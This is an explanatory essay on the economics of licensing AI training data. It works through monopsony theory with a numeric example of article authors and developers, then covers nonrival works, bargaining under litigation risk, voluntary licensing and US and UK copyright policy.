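# Compulsory licences or market bargaining for AI training data: buyer power, creators' prices and lost output

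## What a dominant buyer takes and what it destroys

Developers train generative AI systems, which produce text, images, music or computer code, by running very large numbers of existing works through a model and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts those works well. Some developers copy the works without asking. Others buy a licence to copy them for a set period, often with a steady supply of clean files. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that most of these licences are non-exclusive, so a publisher can sell the same archive to several developers. The prices it lists include $5,000 for a book title from HarperCollins (half of it for the author), €0.30 to €2 for an independent music track and $1 to $4 for a minute of video. Large archives sell for a lump sum, as when News Corp agreed to supply OpenAI for more than $250 million over five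 years. Developers also commission new material. As the law firm Sidley points out in *Technology and Life Sciences Transactions* (2026), the model generally runs without the dataset once training is over, so a creator who later regrets the deal has little left to withhold.

The price is in dispute partly because it is unclear whether developers in the United States need permission at all. American copyright law excuses some copying as "fair use", and Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported on 5 November 2026 that the courts had not settled whether training qualifies. On 29 September a federal appeals court had rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, a legal-search start-up sued by Thomson Reuters. The Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, thinks the ruling should worry generative AI defendants (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters'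 Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*), but the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). The price is also in dispute because a few buyers do most of the buying, and they do it in private. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, gathered 73 publicly known data deals. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them, and in 57 nobody disclosed the amount. Creators and regulators who think an offer is too low therefore have almost nothing to compare it with.

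If these buyers can pay less than competing buyers would, as suspected, two harms may follow. Income may move from creators to developers while creators make just as many works as before, which economists call a transfer. Or creators may make fewer works, including fewer that are worth more than they cost, and the value lost to everyone is called deadweight loss. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson set out the theory that separates the two in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). She called a market with one dominant buyer, which can lower the price it pays by buying less, a "monopsony", a word suggested by the classicist B. L. Hallward. A market with a few such buyers is an oligopsony.

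### One buyer, one price

This example uses an invented market for new works of one kind, such as short technical articles. Counting both time and money, the cheapest article costs its author 1 to write, the next 2 and the sixtieth 60, in arbitrary units of money. An author writes only if the price covers that cost, so a price of 40 brings 40 articles and a price of 60 brings 60. This relation between price and the number of works on offer is the supply curve. Each further article improves a model a little less than the one before, and the Qth is worth 120 − Q to a developer. The next section covers existing works separately, because payment cannot change their number.

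When there are many developers, competition sets the price. At a price of 50, authors would write 50 articles. Another article would be worth about 70 to some developer, who would offer more than 50 to get it. Bidding continues until the price reaches 60, when authors sell 60 articles and the last is worth exactly what it cost to write.

Now suppose one developer is the only buyer. It cannot see what each article costs its author, so it offers everyone the same price. To buy a 41st article, it must raise that price from 40 to 41 for everyone, including the 40 authors who would have sold for 40. Its bill rises from 40 × 40 = 1,600 to 41 × 41 = 1,681, an increase of 81, though the author of the 41st article receives only 41. Economists call this increase the marginal outlay; for a bill of Q × Q it is 2Q. The 41st article is worth 79 to the developer, so the developer does not buy it. It stops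 where the value of another article, 120 − Q, equals the marginal outlay, 2Q, which gives 40 articles at a price of 40.

The last article it buys is worth 80 and sells for 40, and that gap is the markdown. Its size depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the number of works on offer rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is ε, a buyer who wants 1 per cent more works must pay 1/ε per cent more for all of them, so marginal outlay equals the price times (1 + 1/ε). Setting this equal to the value of the last work gives

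(value − price) / price = 1/ε.

In the example, a price 10 per cent higher always brings 10 per cent more articles, so ε is 1 and the markdown should equal the price. It does, since (80 − 40) / 40 = 1. With an elasticity of 4, the markdown would be a quarter of the price, and if the smallest price cut drove every seller away, it would be zero. Naidu and Posner (2021), in *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law*, also use this form of the formula, measuring the gap against the wage. Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, measures it against the worker's value to the firm, which gives 1/(1 + ε). The same gap of 40 is then a markdown of 50 per cent instead of 100, so estimates that use different measures can't be compared directly.

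Rival buyers shrink the gap. In the simplest oligopsony model, each buyer decides how much to buy while taking the others' purchases as given, and the average markdown becomes H/ε. H is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the buyers' market shares: 1 for a single buyer, one half for two equal ones. If two equal developers divide the demand for articles between them, they end up buying 48 in all at a price of 48, with the last article worth 72. (This supposes that an article sold to one is lost to the other, as an hour of work would be.)

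### Counting the transfer and the loss

A dominant buyer reduces the market from 60 articles at a price of 60 to 40 articles at a price of 40. Writers receive 20 less for each of the 40 articles that still appear, which transfers 20 × 40 = 800 from them to the developer. The other 20 articles go unwritten. The first of these would have been worth 80 and cost 40, and the last would have been worth exactly its cost, so the lost value is the area of a triangle, half of 40 × 20, or 400.

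Adding up each side's position confirms this. Under competition, authors together earn half of 60 × 60, or 1,800, above their costs. Facing the single buyer, they earn half of 40 × 40, or 800. Of the 1,000 they lose, 800 is transferred to the developer and 200 is what they would have earned on the articles they no longer sell. The developer's surplus, meaning the value of the articles less what it pays for them, rises from 1,800 to 2,400, because it collects the 800 but forgoes 200 on the articles it no longer gets. Authors therefore lose 400 more than the developer gains, and that 400 is the combined loss to the two sides.

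With two equal buyers, the transfer is 12 × 48 = 576 and the deadweight loss is half of 24 × 12, or 144. Adding the second buyer removes nearly two thirds of the deadweight loss but little more than a quarter of the transfer. Creators could therefore have a serious grievance about income in a market where the loss of output is already quite small.

According to the textbooks, taxes and transfers can reverse the shift in income but cannot bring back the missing works. Let a government take a flat 1,000 from the developer and share it among the authors. The authors are back at 1,800 and the developer is down to 1,400. The number of articles is still 40, because neither the tax nor the payment depends on whether anyone writes the 41st, which would still add 81 to the developer's bill and still be worth 79. The missing 400 stays missing, and now the developer bears it. To get the 20 articles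 written, a government has to change what one more article costs the buyer. It can do so by bringing in competing buyers, whose bids stop any one of them from pushing the price down, or by regulating the price. (Subsidies belong with the levies in a later section.)

Buyer power does not reduce output if the buyer can pay each seller exactly the seller's cost. The loss arose because the developer had to pay every author the same. If it knew each author's cost and paid exactly that, the 41st article would add only 41 to its bill, and it would go on to buy all 60. Authors would earn nothing above their costs, and the developer would keep the whole 3,600. Naidu and Posner make the same observation about an employer able to fit each wage perfectly to the worker, who takes everything while the result is efficient. Employers can seldom do this, but training licences are mostly negotiated case by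 case, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found. The better a developer can judge the least that each publisher would accept, the more the harm consists of money transferred to the developer rather than lost works.

### What a price floor does

The textbook remedy is a price floor, a minimum price the buyer must pay. If the floor is 60, the developer pays 60 for each of its first 60 articles, so buying fewer no longer makes the rest cheaper. It keeps buying as long as an article is worth at least 60 to it, which takes it to 60 articles, the competitive number. Under monopsony, a floor above 40 and up to 60 increases sales, whereas in the competitive model forcing a price up can only reduce them. The floor has this effect because the number of willing authors limits sales over that range, and a higher price brings in more authors.

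When the price floor is above 60, the developer's demand limits the number of articles instead. At a floor of 70, it buys 50 articles because the 51st is worth only 69 to it, although authors would write 70 articles at that price. At 80 it buys 40, the same number as with no floor, and at 90 it buys 30.

| Rule | Articles on offer | Articles bought | Authors' gain | Developer's gain | Value lost |
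|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single buyer, no floor (price 40) | 40 | 40 | 800 | 2,400 | 400 |
| Floor of 60 | 60 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Floor of 70 | 70 | 50 | 2,250 | 1,250 | 100 |
| Floor of 80 | 80 | 40 | 2,400 | 800 | 400 |
| Floor of 90 | 90 | 30 | 2,250 | 450 | 900 |

The figures for the higher floors assume that the authors with the lowest costs make the sales. If authors with higher costs get contracts instead, more value is lost than the table shows.

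A regulator does not have to set the floor exactly. At 70 the loss is a quarter of what the monopsonist caused, and any floor between 40 and 80 leaves more articles than no floor. But authors gain most at 80, and at 90 they would do better with a lower floor. An authority that listened only to creators, or an association of creators free to set its price, would therefore choose 80 and destroy as much value as the single buyer did, with the buyer's and creators' gains reversed. The two losses are equal only because the example's supply and demand curves are equally steep. Naidu and Posner reach a similar conclusion about trade unions. They argue that where each extra worker adds less than the one before, whether a union with full control of the wage does better than an unrestrained employer depends on how strongly labour demand and supply respond to the wage.

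### How large the losses are for workers

Most studies that measure buyer power look at employers. In the competitive model, a firm that cuts wages by 10 per cent eventually loses all its workers. Naidu and Dube (2024), in *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, put the share likely to leave at perhaps 20 to 30 per cent, even in the large urban labour markets of rich countries. That is a labour supply elasticity of roughly 2 or 3, which by the formula above implies a markdown of between a third and a half of the wage.

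How much output such a markdown costs depends on a further elasticity. An undated technical note on Columbia University's website, *Calibrating the deadweight loss and factor shares*, separates the supply of workers to one firm, with elasticity β, from the supply of workers to all firms together, with elasticity η. In its simplest version the share of output lost is

1 − (β/(β + 1))^η.

With η at 0.3, the loss is 11.5 per cent of output when β is 2 and 8.3 per cent when β is 3. Adding a 30 per cent tax on labour, which pays for public services, raises the losses to 19.2 and 14.3 per cent, because lower wages also reduce revenue for those services. When η is 0, the loss is zero however large the markdown, because everyone goes on working somewhere and underpayment only transfers money from workers to employers. The distinction between underpayment and lost output is harder to see with a single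 buyer of articles, because the supply to that buyer is the total supply.

Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey (2022), in *Labor Market Power*, use a different method and get larger estimates. They used US Census data to see how firms of different sizes changed pay and employment when states changed their corporate taxes, and fitted a model of the whole economy to the responses. In their central estimate, output is 20.9 per cent below its efficient level. Welfare is 7.6 per cent lower, meaning that households would need that much more consumption to be as well off as in the efficient economy. Only about 30 per cent of the welfare loss comes from the markdowns themselves. Roughly 60 per cent comes from misallocation. The most productive employers have the widest markdowns and hold back their hiring most, so too much work happens at less productive firms. The article market has only one buyer, so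 it cannot show misallocation between buyers. With several developers, misallocation would occur if the one able to make the best use of new works also held back its buying most.

These estimates depend on their models, and Kline explains why a markdown alone does not establish them. If firms lose workers because people have different tastes in jobs, and employers cannot observe those tastes, some worthwhile matches never happen and the markdown is a sign of waste. If the markdown comes entirely from the difficulty of finding other jobs, it can be fully efficient. The economy loses no output when a worker turns down a poor offer for a more productive job elsewhere. Likewise, when one developer declines to buy an article, output is lost only if nobody else puts the article to as good a use.

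### Why antitrust law reaches only part of it

Antitrust law polices mergers, price-fixing and other restraints on competition, so it could help bring in competing buyers. Naidu and Posner want much more of it in labour markets but expect it to solve only part of the problem, because employers' power does not come only from there being few of them. Searching for a job is costly, and workers often do not know what others would pay. Jobs also differ in commute, colleagues and kind of work, so a worker who likes one of them will put up with lower pay there. Robinson described most of this in 1933 without reference to the number of employers. Even Uber drivers, who can switch to the rival service Lyft by opening another app, responded to randomly varied pay with an elasticity of only 4 to 5.

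They split the markdown into two parts. The part due to concentration is the firm's share of local employment divided by the market-wide elasticity, and the rest comes from search and job differences. In one set of estimates they use, the average firm employs 9 per cent of its industry's workers in the county and faces an elasticity of 1.08, which implies a markdown of about 93 per cent of the wage. With a market-wide elasticity of 2.8, concentration accounts for about 3 of those 93 points. Breaking up employers until none had a noticeable share would raise the elasticity each faces from 1.08 to about 1.1 and leave wages at roughly half of what workers add.

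That result is sensitive to the figure of 2.8. Naidu and Posner acknowledge that if the market-wide elasticity is between 0.5 and 1.5, the concentration researchers observe could explain most of the power that firms seem to have. Berger and colleagues also give large employers a bigger role, attributing more than half of the losses to strategic behaviour among them and the uneven markdowns that result. But in their efficient economy the most productive employers are larger than they are now and concentration more than doubles, so their findings give little support for breaking firms up. Both studies suggest rules on pay as well as on market structure. The options Naidu and Posner consider include legal support for unions and boards that set wage floors by industry, occupation and region, as in Australia.

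Both kinds of buyer power probably affect training licences. There are few large buyers, which antitrust law can address. But a publisher who cannot find out what other developers paid for similar archives is in much the same position as a job-seeker who does not know what other firms pay, and blocking a merger between two AI companies would not give that publisher a price to compare.

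## How a licence differs from an hour of work

The single buyer in the article market offered every author one low price, so 20 articles went unwritten and 400 of value was lost. Economists model an employer who hires by the hour in the same way. Copyright licences differ because many of the works already exist, and any number of developers can train on the same one. The owner also often negotiates the price privately with each developer, without either of them knowing what a court would decide if they failed to agree.

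### Works already written

Suppose authors wrote the 60 articles years ago. If a developer pays 60 for each, authors receive 3,600, and if it pays 1 for each, they receive 60. Either way, the articles exist and the developer trains on all of them, so the 3,540 difference is purely a transfer from authors to the developer.

Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, bases his advice on this distinction. He argues that copyright's economic purpose is to encourage future works, not to protect income from old ones. He cites laws that lengthened copyright on existing works, such as the British act of 1814 and the American act of 1998, after which prices rose and creators produced little or nothing extra. This evidence is less relevant to training fees than it may seem, because the added years came at the end of a copyright's life, when they were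 worth little to a working author. A training fee arrives now and can support her while she writes the next book. Peukert allows for this: if creators fund new work with revenue from old work, cutting that revenue will reduce future supply.

The price of old works also affects whether new ones are written, through authors' expectations. An author deciding whether to write an article has to guess what developers will pay once it is finished and its cost is sunk, and the best guide is what they pay for finished articles now. A price of 1 for old articles causes no loss of output today, but if authors expect the same price for new articles and have no other income from writing, only one article will appear next year.

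Owners of existing works can also refuse to sell. A publisher that expects to lose 15 in subscriptions if a model can summarise an article will turn down an offer of 10, even if the article is worth 100 to the developer. The developer then cannot use an article that already exists. Fagan (2026), in a New York University law journal, therefore asks whether owners are likely to withdraw high-value material and whether voluntary bargaining can realistically stop them. Where withdrawal is unlikely, he sees no need for further protection.

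A licence is most like labour when a developer commissions new material. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give the example of Mercor, which has about $450 million in annual recurring revenue and connects AI developers with specialists who write training data to order. Such work usually pays by the hour, and the platform adds its own fee. The buyer decides how much to pay before the work exists, so Robinson's theory applies almost unchanged.

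A low price for new works can reduce their quality as well as their number. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models creators who choose how much effort to put in and a single AI firm that pays them for each unit. Effort h costs the creator ch²/2, so she supplies more only as the price rises, and the firm must pay ch per unit, or ch² in all. If her work does not depend on common trends, each unit of effort is worth 1 to the firm. As a single buyer, the firm again faces a marginal outlay of twice the price, so it does best at h = 1/(2c), half the efficient level of 1/c.

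Creators whose works resemble one another lose less. The more of their effort the firm already has, the less an extra unit is worth, so when the firm cuts back, the next unit quickly becomes valuable again. In a large market of identical creators, effort settles at about 79 per cent of the efficient level. Dai and colleagues call the extra loss to creators of more original work an "originality penalty". Their remedy is to combine a price per unit of effort, which encourages effort, with a fixed sum, which divides the gains. The model assumes that the firm can measure effort and that creators earn nothing elsewhere, so at a price of zero they do no work. Real authors also have readers who pay them, which should make the losses smaller.

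### One work, many users

Training on an article leaves it intact for the next developer. Economists call such goods nonrival. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that society may gain when many firms use the same data, but a firm that fears being overtaken by competitors may hoard its data.

In the earlier example of articles not yet written, suppose there is a second developer who values them exactly as the first does. Both can train on every article, so the Qth is now worth 2 × (120 − Q) in total. Writing is worthwhile until that total equals the cost of the last article, Q. This gives 80 articles, compared with 60 for one developer. The eightieth costs 80 to write and is worth 40 to each developer, so neither would pay for it alone, but together they can just cover its cost. If articles were like hours of work, the efficient number would also be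 80, but each developer would get only 40 of them, and the total gain would be 4,800 instead of 9,600.

Too few works may then appear even if nobody uses buyer power. If the first developer commissions articles at their full cost and the second copies them free, the first stops at 60, because the next article would cost more than it is worth to that developer alone. Another 20 articles, which would have added 600, are never written.

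High prices cause a loss too. Once the 80 articles exist, letting another developer copy them costs almost nothing. If authors charge each developer 60 per article, each takes 60 articles and leaves 20 unused, and together the two forgo 2,000 of value. A start-up that valued every article at 10 would buy none at a price of 40, and 800 of value would be lost. In a labour market, by contrast, a worker whom one employer cannot afford is free to work for another. A dominant buyer that pushes down the price of existing works may even widen their use, if smaller developers get the lower price as well.

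No uniform price both pays authors enough to write and keeps the work open to everyone who could use it. Authors will write the eightieth article only if they receive 80 for it, but once it is written, any price above zero may exclude someone. The solution is to charge each developer according to what the work is worth to it, which means 40 for each of the two large developers and something under 10 for the start-up. Prices bargained deal by deal can come closer to this than one posted price, provided that owners can tell how much each developer values the work.

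An exclusive licence can pay creators well and still be inefficient. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that exclusivity earns a higher price. If one developer bought sole use of the 80 articles, their authors might do very well, but the other developer would lose articles worth 6,400 to it.

Who owns the rights therefore affects how widely works spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports Jones and Tonetti's finding that firms that own data sell too little of it, while consumers who own it sell to many firms and come close to the best outcome, as long as selling is cheap. A ban on sales can be worse than either. In their model, though, data is a by-product of shopping or driving, and nobody has to be paid to produce it. Their result supports wide licensing of works that exist, but does not show how many new ones authors will write.

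Adding up every developer's value can also overstate the gain. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), a proposal for valuing company data, notes that a non-exclusive licence may lose value with each further licence granted. Part of that fall is no loss to society, because when two developers offer the same improvement, competition lowers what they can charge and their users keep the difference. But if the second model's answers merely repeat the first's, the second copy of the work is worth less to society, and the efficient number of articles lies between 60 and 80.

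Sharing also weakens the usual remedy for monopsony, which is competition from another buyer. A second employer raises wages because a worker can sell each hour to only one of them. A creator can sell non-exclusive licences to two developers, so neither has to outbid the other, though the second fee may matter a great deal to her.

### Bargaining with a lawsuit in the background

Suppose a developer could train without permission on an existing work that is worth 100 to it. The creator could then sue, and both sides think she would have a one-in-four chance of winning 60, so her claim is worth 15 before legal costs. The case would cost her 3 and the developer 5, so she expects to gain 12 from suing and the developer expects to lose 20.

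Each side's outside option is what it gets without a deal. The creator will not accept less than 12. The developer will not pay more than 20, because it could train on the work anyway and expect to end up with 80. Any price in between suits both, since a deal saves 8 in legal costs. The price they agree on depends on their patience and bargaining skill. If they split the saving evenly, the price is 16.

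The value of the work to the developer does not appear in that calculation, so the price would still fall between 12 and 20 if the work were worth 1,000. More buyers would not change the range either. Ten developers can all train on the same work, and each faces its own lawsuit and will pay 12 to 20. The creator collects ten fees, but breaking up the largest AI company would not raise any of them.

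A change in the law would change the price range. If her chance of winning in court rose to one half, the range would become 27 to 35. If courts reliably stopped developers from using unlicensed works, the developer would have to license her work or go without it, and she could ask for anything up to 100. If courts held all training lawful, she could not charge for permission, though she might still charge for access.

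American law has been moving between these situations. Dai and colleagues recount that in Bartz v. Anthropic, a court held in 2025 that training was fair use for books the company had bought but not for books it had downloaded from pirate sites. In Kadrey v. Meta, on very similar facts, another judge excused the pirated copies too, but said that a better-prepared case could have gone the other way. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors did not change the number of buyers, but according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Resets Balance of Power for Content Creators* (2025), it gave owners leverage they had lacked.

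Uncertainty about who would win in court can also prevent a deal. If the creator puts her chances of winning at one half and the developer puts them at one quarter, she wants at least 27 and the developer offers at most 20, so they go to court. Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright* counted 87 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States as of March 2026.

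A value of 100 is high for a single work. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag estimates that any one book or post contributes approximately zero to a large model. If a work were worth 5 to a developer and using it without a licence carried a legal risk of 20, a developer able to choose individual works would leave it out. It would pay at most 5 for a licence, and negotiating one would often cost more than that. Sag concludes that developers can make deals only with owners of large collections.

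Some deals buy more than protection from a lawsuit. Sag observes that Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts and could not sue over them, yet Google and OpenAI pay it for reliable access. Developers also pay for access to paywalled material, because without a deal they must do without it or find another source. Enders Analysis' *AI, press and licensing* (2024) judged that publishers' bargaining position is strongest for up-to-date material, which developers need for grounding (fetching works to answer a question). Lawsuits set the price mainly for works that a developer can already reach. A developer may also pay more than avoiding a lawsuit is worth to it. An article in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, suggests that large AI firms license content they could probably use for free, because the precedent may hurt competitors.

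Paying for training data can also change the market for human work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock-photo library, that sells both creators' works and AI output trained on them. A creator who leaves takes her training data with her. When the platform pays nothing for data, it has to keep the price of human work low enough for the weaker of two creators to go on selling. When it must share its AI revenue, her share is enough to keep her on the platform, so the platform raises the price of human work and her sales fall to zero. Both creators earn more. Total surplus also rises because customers move to output that suits them better, but customers end up worse off. The result depends on her being able to withdraw her data, a threat that matters most where the platform needs new material.

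### A smaller share of the same total

A negotiated lump sum gives a single buyer no reason to cut its purchases, because an extra article no longer raises the price of the others. Suppose a publisher offers all 60 articles as one package, to be written once the contract is signed. They cost 1,800 to write and are worth 5,400 to the developer, so any sum between those figures leaves both sides better off. Cutting the package to 40 articles would lose 400 of gains that they could have shared.

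A dominant developer might bargain the publisher down to 2,000. That is about 33 per article, less than the 40 that the monopsonist paid, but all 60 articles are still published. A low average price is therefore poor evidence of lost output unless one also knows how the parties reached it.

Hummel (2021), in *Monopsony Power, Income Taxation and Welfare*, models the labour case formally. An employer knows that a worker produces n per unit of effort and offers her a package of effort l and pay z, keeping nl − z if she accepts. She accepts if her pay minus the burden of the effort, φ(l), at least matches her outside option. Without taxes, the employer earns most by choosing the effort at which the last unit adds as much to output as to her burden, or n = φ′(l). Her outside option therefore affects only the pay, not the effort.

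Suppose n is 10 and the burden is l²/2. Effort is then 10, output is 100 and the burden is 50, which leaves a surplus of 50 to divide. A competitive employer pays the worker 100. An employer with full monopsony power pays her 50, just enough to compensate her for the burden, and she still supplies 10 units of effort. Hummel defines monopsony power as the share of the surplus that the employer keeps. He quotes the economist Alan Krueger, who argued in 2018 that employers' growing power had mainly reduced workers' share of the total without changing the total itself.

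The harm in this model depends on who owns the profits. Monopsony power narrows the gap between more and less able workers but widens the gap between people who own many shares and people who own few. A government that could tax away all pure profits would reverse the second effect without causing other losses. In practice, profit taxes discourage investment or send profits to tax havens, as Hummel shows in extensions of the model. When he fits it to the American economy, removing monopsony power changes welfare by between −2.49 and +8.90 per cent of GDP, depending on how concentrated share ownership is among people whose income the government values least. He treats those figures as upper bounds, because his calculation attributes all pure profits to monopsony.

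The total does shrink once people face a cost of taking part that the employer cannot see. If the employer keeps 30 of the 50, anyone whose cost of taking a job exceeds 20 stays at home, although employing anyone with a cost below 50 would be worthwhile. When someone with a cost of 35 stays out, 15 of value is lost. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because one side has to sink a cost while the other takes part of the return.

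Authors often bear the cost of writing before they negotiate a licence. Say a book costs 60 to write, will bring its author 40 from readers and would be worth 100 to one developer. If she expects a licence fee of 20, she breaks even and may as well write it. If she expects 12, she doesn't write it, and at least 80 of net value is lost. Once the book existed, she and the developer could have agreed on either fee.

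### When a low price is only a transfer

A low price for existing works merely transfers income if their owners license them anyway and authors neither need the money to keep working nor treat the price as a forecast of what new works will earn. An archive whose contributors have all died is a good example. For new works, a low price is merely a transfer if each author's combined income from readers and all developers still covers the cost of the work. Agreeing on the whole package before anyone starts writing helps, because the developer then has to cover any cost that other income does not. The package will still be too small if it leaves out the works' value to other developers.

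Output falls when a buyer sets one price for everybody and buys less to keep that price low. It also falls when authors must pay for the work up front and expect to recover too little afterwards. When owners withhold works that developers value more than the owners would lose by licensing them, value is lost because the works go unused, even if the number of works stays the same. The size of the loss depends on how many authors or owners are close to giving up, and on how many developers would have used what they withheld. A lump sum for an archive and the next five years' articles can be a pure transfer for the archive but reduce the output of new articles.

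## Leaving the price to voluntary deals

Many rightsholders want developers to ask permission first and then agree a price with each owner, with no rate set by law. The Copyright Alliance has argued for this in the United States. Stratton (2025), a former deputy general counsel of the Association of American Publishers, made the case for books and news in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible*, published in the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts. In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) recommends a "licensing-first" approach.

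### The case for asking first

An owner usually knows better than a regulator what a licence will cost it. The publisher in the last section refused an offer of 10 because it expected to lose 15 in subscriptions. If the article were worth only 12 to the developer, the publisher would be right to refuse. A legal right to take the article for 10 would leave the developer 2 better off and the publisher 5 worse off, and no authority could prevent that without knowing about the 15. (Some of the 15 may be money that readers save, which would make the combined loss smaller.)

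The power to refuse also gives owners bargaining strength. In the lawsuit example, the most the creator could ask rose from 20 to 100 once courts reliably stopped unlicensed use. A compulsory licence removes that power and makes the legal rate a ceiling, because a developer that can always have the work at that rate never needs to offer more. If an authority fixed a price of 40 in the article market when competing developers would have bid 60, authors would write 40 articles and 400 of value would be lost, as with a single buyer. Such a mistake is most likely while the market is young and few prices are public.

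The number of deals is growing. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, had recorded 120 agreements worldwide by December 2025, according to the Lords committee. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) puts the number at about 280 by April 2026. The Copyright Alliance keeps a running list of licences, *AI Licensing* (2025), intended to show that the market is "robust and expanding".

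But developers are paying for different things in these deals. Roxanne Carter of Google told the Lords committee that her company does not think it should license freely available web content for training, though it sees a market developing for archives and specialised datasets. Reema Selhi of DACS, a collecting society for visual artists, said the deals announced are typically "content deals rather than copyright licences", which give developers access to files. Stratton suspects that developers choose such labels for legal reasons. A court weighing fair use considers whether the copying harms a market for licences, so a developer that relies on fair use has a reason to sign few licences and to call them something else. Each explanation could be right for some deals. If Carter's view is typical of developers, though, the growing number of deals is weak evidence of a market for works that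 anyone can already read online.

Stratton mainly argues that a developer would not need many licences. He considers only professional text. His former employer has about 110 members, and a licence with one publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles. Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used, held about 190,000. He also cites a study by the publisher Ziff Davis, which found that fifteen news groups, including Ziff Davis, accounted for 9.91 per cent of the web addresses in OpenWebText, a public training dataset, and 12.04 per cent of those in its successor. He adds that even opponents of licensing concede that the largest companies could pay. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for instance, told the US Copyright Office that a multi-billion-dollar company might be able to afford licences but that start-ups could not.

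He adds that no single refusal would do a developer much harm, and quotes Meta's statement that training data is "highly substitutable". This answers the fear that owners will use refusals to demand excessive prices, but it weakens the argument that relies on owners' bargaining strength. If a model works as well without a publisher's books, its developer will pay little for them. Refusing then helps owners most when their works have no close substitute or when many of them refuse together.

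### What the US Copyright Office advised

The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress, drew on more than 10,000 public comments for *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) and recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention. Its main objection to compulsory licences is that fixed rates and terms become embedded in an industry and are hard to undo. One example is the compulsory licence for recording songs, which Congress created in 1909 because it feared a monopoly in player-piano rolls. When Congress was revising the law in the 1960s, record producers thought the licence too important to lose, and some music owners who opposed it in principle were willing to accept a milder version. New compulsory licences can also take years to design, and the proceedings that set their rates are often expensive.

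Few commenters on either side wanted a compulsory licence for training. The Copyright Alliance told the US Copyright Office that such a licence would destroy incentives to create and publish, and music publishers objected that owners would lose the choice of whom to do business with. Technology companies argued that training does not infringe copyright and needs no licence.

The Office gave voluntary deals qualified support. It thought they could work where developers want valuable material that owners can license in bulk, such as popular music and stock photographs, and noted that some companies had trained models entirely on licensed or public-domain works. But it did not think existing deals proved that licensing could meet every training need. If the market failed for particular kinds of work, the Office would consider extended collective licences, which let owners opt out, before a compulsory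 rate. It also suspected that uncertainty about fair use was distorting the market, since some developers sign licences out of caution and others hold back, hoping to win in court. Today's deals are therefore a poor guide to how a voluntary market would work once the law was settled.

The document's standing is uncertain. The Office released it as a "pre-publication version", and the government dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) left open whether new leadership would embrace it. The White House's recommendations of March 2026 take a similar line on licensing, but not on fair use. As Jurcys and Fenwick summarise them, they suggest that Congress explore voluntary licensing, but they treat training as fair use and leave the question to the courts.

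### Britain has not decided

When it opened a consultation in December 2024, the British government favoured a text and data mining exception that would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to unless the owner opted out. According to the law firm Wiggin, 81 per cent of respondents instead backed a requirement to obtain licences. But creators and developers agreed that the government should stay out of licensing deals.

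In its report of 6 March 2026, the Lords committee urged ministers to rule out a copyright exception with an opt-out, legally require large developers to disclose their training data and reach a final decision within twelve months. It saw little evidence that weaker copyright would greatly expand the British AI industry, and it thought an exception would remove the incentive to license. Alongside bargaining, it suggested exploring a right to payment that individual creators could not sign away, to make sure that money reached them.

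The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March, concluded that the price of licences should remain a matter for commercial negotiation, according to Berry and Huang of the law firm Linklaters. In its reply to the Lords, described in SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), the government said that the law already requires licences and that it would not intervene directly in the licensing market. It had no preferred reform, but it is setting up a pilot marketplace, the Creative Content Exchange, where institutions such as The National Archives will test ways of licensing digitised collections.

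Little changed over the next few months. On 27 August, responding to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, the government said it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable and supported both industries. In a letter of 13 October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the committee that oversees culture policy, complained that the government had yet to set out any regulatory action and asked which minister was now responsible (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

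Delay affects the price. A developer that thinks training may soon be free gains by waiting, and the British Copyright Council told the Lords committee that the possibility of a copyright exception was discouraging deals. The committee had cited Australia as a government that had publicly ruled one out, but by 20 October IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) was describing a leaked Australian plan for an opt-out.

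It is also unclear how much the existing licence requirement is worth to a British copyright owner. Copyright is territorial, and developers generally train their largest models outside the UK. In 2025 the High Court rejected a claim by Getty Images, a picture agency, that Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, had infringed its copyright in the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal. If owners cannot enforce a refusal, negotiated prices will reflect little more than the value of access.

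### The cost of clearing rights

Critics of licensing say that no developer could obtain all the permissions it would need. Microsoft told the Lords committee that high-performing models train on the equivalent of tens of billions of news articles. Copyright arises automatically, without registration, so many owners are not on any list. In comments to the Copyright Office, Meta said it would be impossible to find everyone who wrote casual material such as online reviews, let alone negotiate with each of them. Even a traceable work may have several owners. The copyright scholar Daniel Gervais told the Office that smaller users in particular could not reasonably be expected to identify and contact every rightsholder in every work. An author and a publisher may also disagree about which of them holds the right to license training under their contract.

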